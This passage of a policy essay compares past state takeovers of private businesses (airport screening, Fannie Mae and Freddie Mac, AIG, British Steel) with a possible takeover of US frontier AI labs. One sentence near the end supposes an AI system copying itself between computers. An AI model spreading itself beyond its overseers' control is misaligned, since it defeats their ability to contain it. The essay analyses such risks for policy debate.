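Before September 2001, American airlines hired contractors to screen passengers. The contractors paid screeners so little that turnover at the 19 largest airports averaged 126% a year in the late 1990s, according to congressional auditors.

After the attacks of 11 September, the Senate voted 100–0 to make airport screening a federal job. Many House Republicans wanted to keep the private contractors and supervise them more closely, but Congress agreed on a bill, and President George W. Bush signed it on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks. The new Transportation Security Administration had a year to replace the contractors' staff. It hired more than 50,000 people and met the deadline at nearly every airport. Airlines were mostly glad to give up an expensive duty that could expose them to huge lawsuits.

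One contractor, Huntleigh, sued for compensation. In *Huntleigh USA v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court ruled that the government owed it nothing. Congress had ruined Huntleigh's business by taking over passenger screening, but the government had not taken the company's contracts or other property.

Congress could try the same approach with AI by making the training of frontier models a federal job and leaving the labs with their shares, offices and weights. A lab would argue that the law had destroyed the value of its property, and a court might be more sympathetic than it was to Huntleigh because so much more would be at stake. Still, this would probably be much cheaper than buying the labs. The harder part would be finding staff, since the 2001 law required only 100 hours of training for a new screener and a frontier researcher needs far more.

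### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American mortgages. Congress created both companies, but private shareholders owned them in 2008, when falling house prices brought them close to collapse. On 30 July, President Bush signed a law that established the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). FHFA says the law gave it authority to place the companies in conservatorship. A conservator runs a troubled company in place of its directors, while the shareholders keep their shares.

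The agency used this power 38 days later, on 6 September. According to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*, both boards consented. They had little choice, because Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had made clear that the government would act with or without them. The law also protected directors from shareholders' lawsuits if they consented.

When the Federal Housing Finance Agency put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship in 2008, it described this as a way of returning the companies to normal business. They were still in conservatorship in 2025. A government that takes over a company in an emergency may find it hard to give up control, particularly if the company becomes profitable again, as these two did.

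AIG, an insurer, had no special charter from Congress. It had guaranteed investments backed by risky mortgages, and as those investments lost value, its customers demanded cash. According to *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost, 2017), AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on Friday 12 September 2008 that it urgently needed $13–18 billion. By the end of the weekend it needed more than $75 billion.

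The law let the Federal Reserve make emergency loans "in unusual and exigent circumstances". On 16 September it offered AIG $85 billion, on condition that the government got 79.9% of the company. Paulson also required the chief executive to leave. All but one of the directors thought this was better than bankruptcy, and the board accepted that day. AIG later repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees, and by the end of 2012 the government had sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

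Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders. Its chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. After a 37-day trial, the judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve could lend money under its emergency law but could not take shares in return. But he awarded the shareholders nothing, because without the loan their shares would have been worth nothing.

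In 2017 the appeals court threw out even the finding that the government had broken the law. Prost held that any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG itself, whose board had refused to sue. She did not decide whether the government could lawfully take the shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

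The trial judge's reasoning about money would not help a government that seized a healthy lab. AIG's owners would have had nothing without the government, but Anthropic's shares were worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price without its help.

The appeals court's reasoning might matter more. AIG issued new shares to the government, which reduced the value of existing shares. If officials seized existing shares instead, their owners could presumably sue for themselves. But under a plan like Senator Sanders's, in which companies issue new shares to a public fund, the company might have to bring the case. It might be less likely to sue once the fund could vote on who sat on the company's board.

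### British Steel

In a single day in April 2025, the British Parliament gave ministers control of British Steel, a private company that runs the country's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in Lincolnshire. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, had bought it out of insolvency in 2020 and by 2025 reported losing £700,000 a day. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

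On 24 March 2025 the government offered Jingye £500 million to help it replace the furnaces with electric ones. Jingye turned this down and began consulting on closure. On 28 March officials advised ministers that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and suggested helping the local area instead. The business department had no budget or legal power to step in. Three days later it learnt that someone was cancelling or diverting the plant's orders of raw materials. Without raw materials a blast furnace cools, and restarting it is very expensive.

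Ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April and published a five-page bill less than two hours before the debates began. The bill became law that day. The Act let the business secretary tell a steel company in England how to use its plant, and made it a crime to disobey. If the company did not comply, officials could do anything with the plant that the company could. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and the company's accounts, although Jingye still owned every share. This was a takeover by command, in the terms used here.

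The law had few safeguards. Ghazi points out in *Anything but Ironclad* that it had no expiry date and that ministers did not have to put their instructions before Parliament. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to fix this, but dropped them when the government promised regular updates. An emergency law on AI would probably have similar gaps. Legislators with only a few hours to work seem unlikely to design an independent technical board with power over training runs.

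Officials kept both furnaces going, but on 25 April the plant was one day from falling below its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. Over the following nine months production missed its target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old. The department brought in about 32 extra staff and paid the accountancy firm EY £13 million for advice.

By the end of January 2026 the intervention had cost £377 million. The National Audit Office's *Government spends £377 million in 9 months* reports a running cost of about £1.3 million a day, with no set budget or end date. By May the government had provided about £484 million in working capital, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026). All of this money had to come from existing budgets.

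On the day the 2025 Act passed, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told MPs that nationalisation was "likely still an option", according to PoliticsHome's *Bill To Save British Steel Passes In One Day* (2025). Fifteen months later, on 15 July 2026, the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026) received royal assent, and ministers immediately used it to move British Steel into public ownership. The next day, Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs that an independent valuer would decide what Jingye was owed and that the amount "could be nil" (Hansard's *British Steel* (2026)).

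Jingye says it has invested more than £1.2 billion in British Steel (ABC News, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*, 2026). Within days of the nationalization, it demanded compensation and opened talks under investment treaties, which could lead to international arbitration. China's foreign ministry warned that the outcome would affect how Chinese investors saw Britain (Associated Press, *Chinese company demands compensation from the UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). Jingye was still asking for "adequate compensation" on 25 August (Arnoldi, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026).

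Britain has a frontier lab in one sense, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could pass a similar law about it in a day. But DeepMind's owner is American, and the US government would probably object at least as loudly as China's did. Google could also keep the weights and most of the computers in other countries, while Jingye could not move a blast furnace out of Scunthorpe.

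### What the takeovers had in common

The table compares these cases with the position of the American labs in December 2026.

| Case | Private owners to displace | Makers' or owners' position | Statute | Visible crisis | Skill within the state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–46 | Almost none | Scientists asked for state action | Wartime powers, then the 1946 Act | World war | Little at first; hired scientists and contractors | State monopoly |
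| Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | A few new companies | Scientists asked for a pause and guidelines | None; bills failed | None | Strong, at the NIH | Rules for funded research |
| Railways, 1917–20 | Many, mostly solvent | Mostly cooperated, with guaranteed income | Ready for 16 months | War and blocked lines | Little; used railway managers | State control for 26 months |
| Airport screening, 2001–02 | Contractors | Airlines willing, contractors not | Passed in 69 days | Terrorist attacks | Little; trained new staff | Permanent federal job |
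| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Shareholders of failing companies | Boards consented under pressure | Passed 38 days earlier | Financial crisis | Some, at the regulator | State control, still in place in 2025 |
| AIG, 2008 | Shareholders of a failing company | Board accepted | Old lending law, doubtful for shares | Financial crisis | Little; replaced the chief executive | 79.9% stake, sold by 2012 |
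| British Steel, 2025–26 | One, losing money | Owner wanted to close the furnaces | Passed in a day | Furnaces about to go cold | Little; used advisers and existing staff | Command, then ownership |
| US frontier labs, December 2026 | Many, worth trillions of dollars | Founders ask for rules | None for a takeover | Hacking incidents, no disaster | Some testers, no frontier developers | Lesser controls |

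Every takeover of a private business in the table came during or soon after a crisis that the public could see. The biologists had no accident to point to, and their warnings led to the weakest controls.

The governments that succeeded also had a statute to use, either one already in place or one that legislators passed during the crisis. Truman had a war but no suitable statute when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and he lost in court. No American law authorises the takeover of a lab today, but in the right kind of crisis Congress might pass one in weeks. Even that could be too long. The attacks of 2001 were over by the time Congress voted, and Scunthorpe still had some ore, whereas an AI system that was copying itself between computers could do more harm every day.

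Most of the owners were also failing or willing to be taken over. AIG needed the money, the airlines wanted to stop screening passengers, and the railways got a guaranteed income. By this standard, the easiest lab to take over would be one that had run out of cash, which is when Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in. But a lab is most likely to run out of cash because customers and investors have lost interest in it. The founders' warnings are about the lab with the most capable model in the world, which will probably be able to raise all the money it wants.

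A lack of skill did not stop any of these governments. They took over first, then hired contractors, kept the old managers or trained new staff. Officials who were frightened enough would probably do the same with a frontier lab, even if the takeover went badly. So doubts about whether a government could run a lab are a better argument against trying than evidence that it won't try.

These are only seven cases, and it is easy to choose them with hindsight. Governments have lived through many crises without taking anything over. Ten days after the attacks of 2001, Congress approved $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees for the airlines and left them in private hands. In 2008 the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and it put money into hundreds of banks without running them. Suppose that governments had faced 100 comparable crises and responded to five of them with a takeover.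 All five takeovers would have followed a crisis, but a crisis would have led to a takeover only 5% of the time. (The 100 is invented, and nobody has an agreed list to count from.)

None of the seven cases involved a profitable industry whose leaders called their own product a threat to humanity. The railways made money, but their leaders didn't consider trains a threat to humanity. Szilard feared what fission might do to the world, but he had no shareholders, and he went to the government partly because he needed help paying for the experiments.
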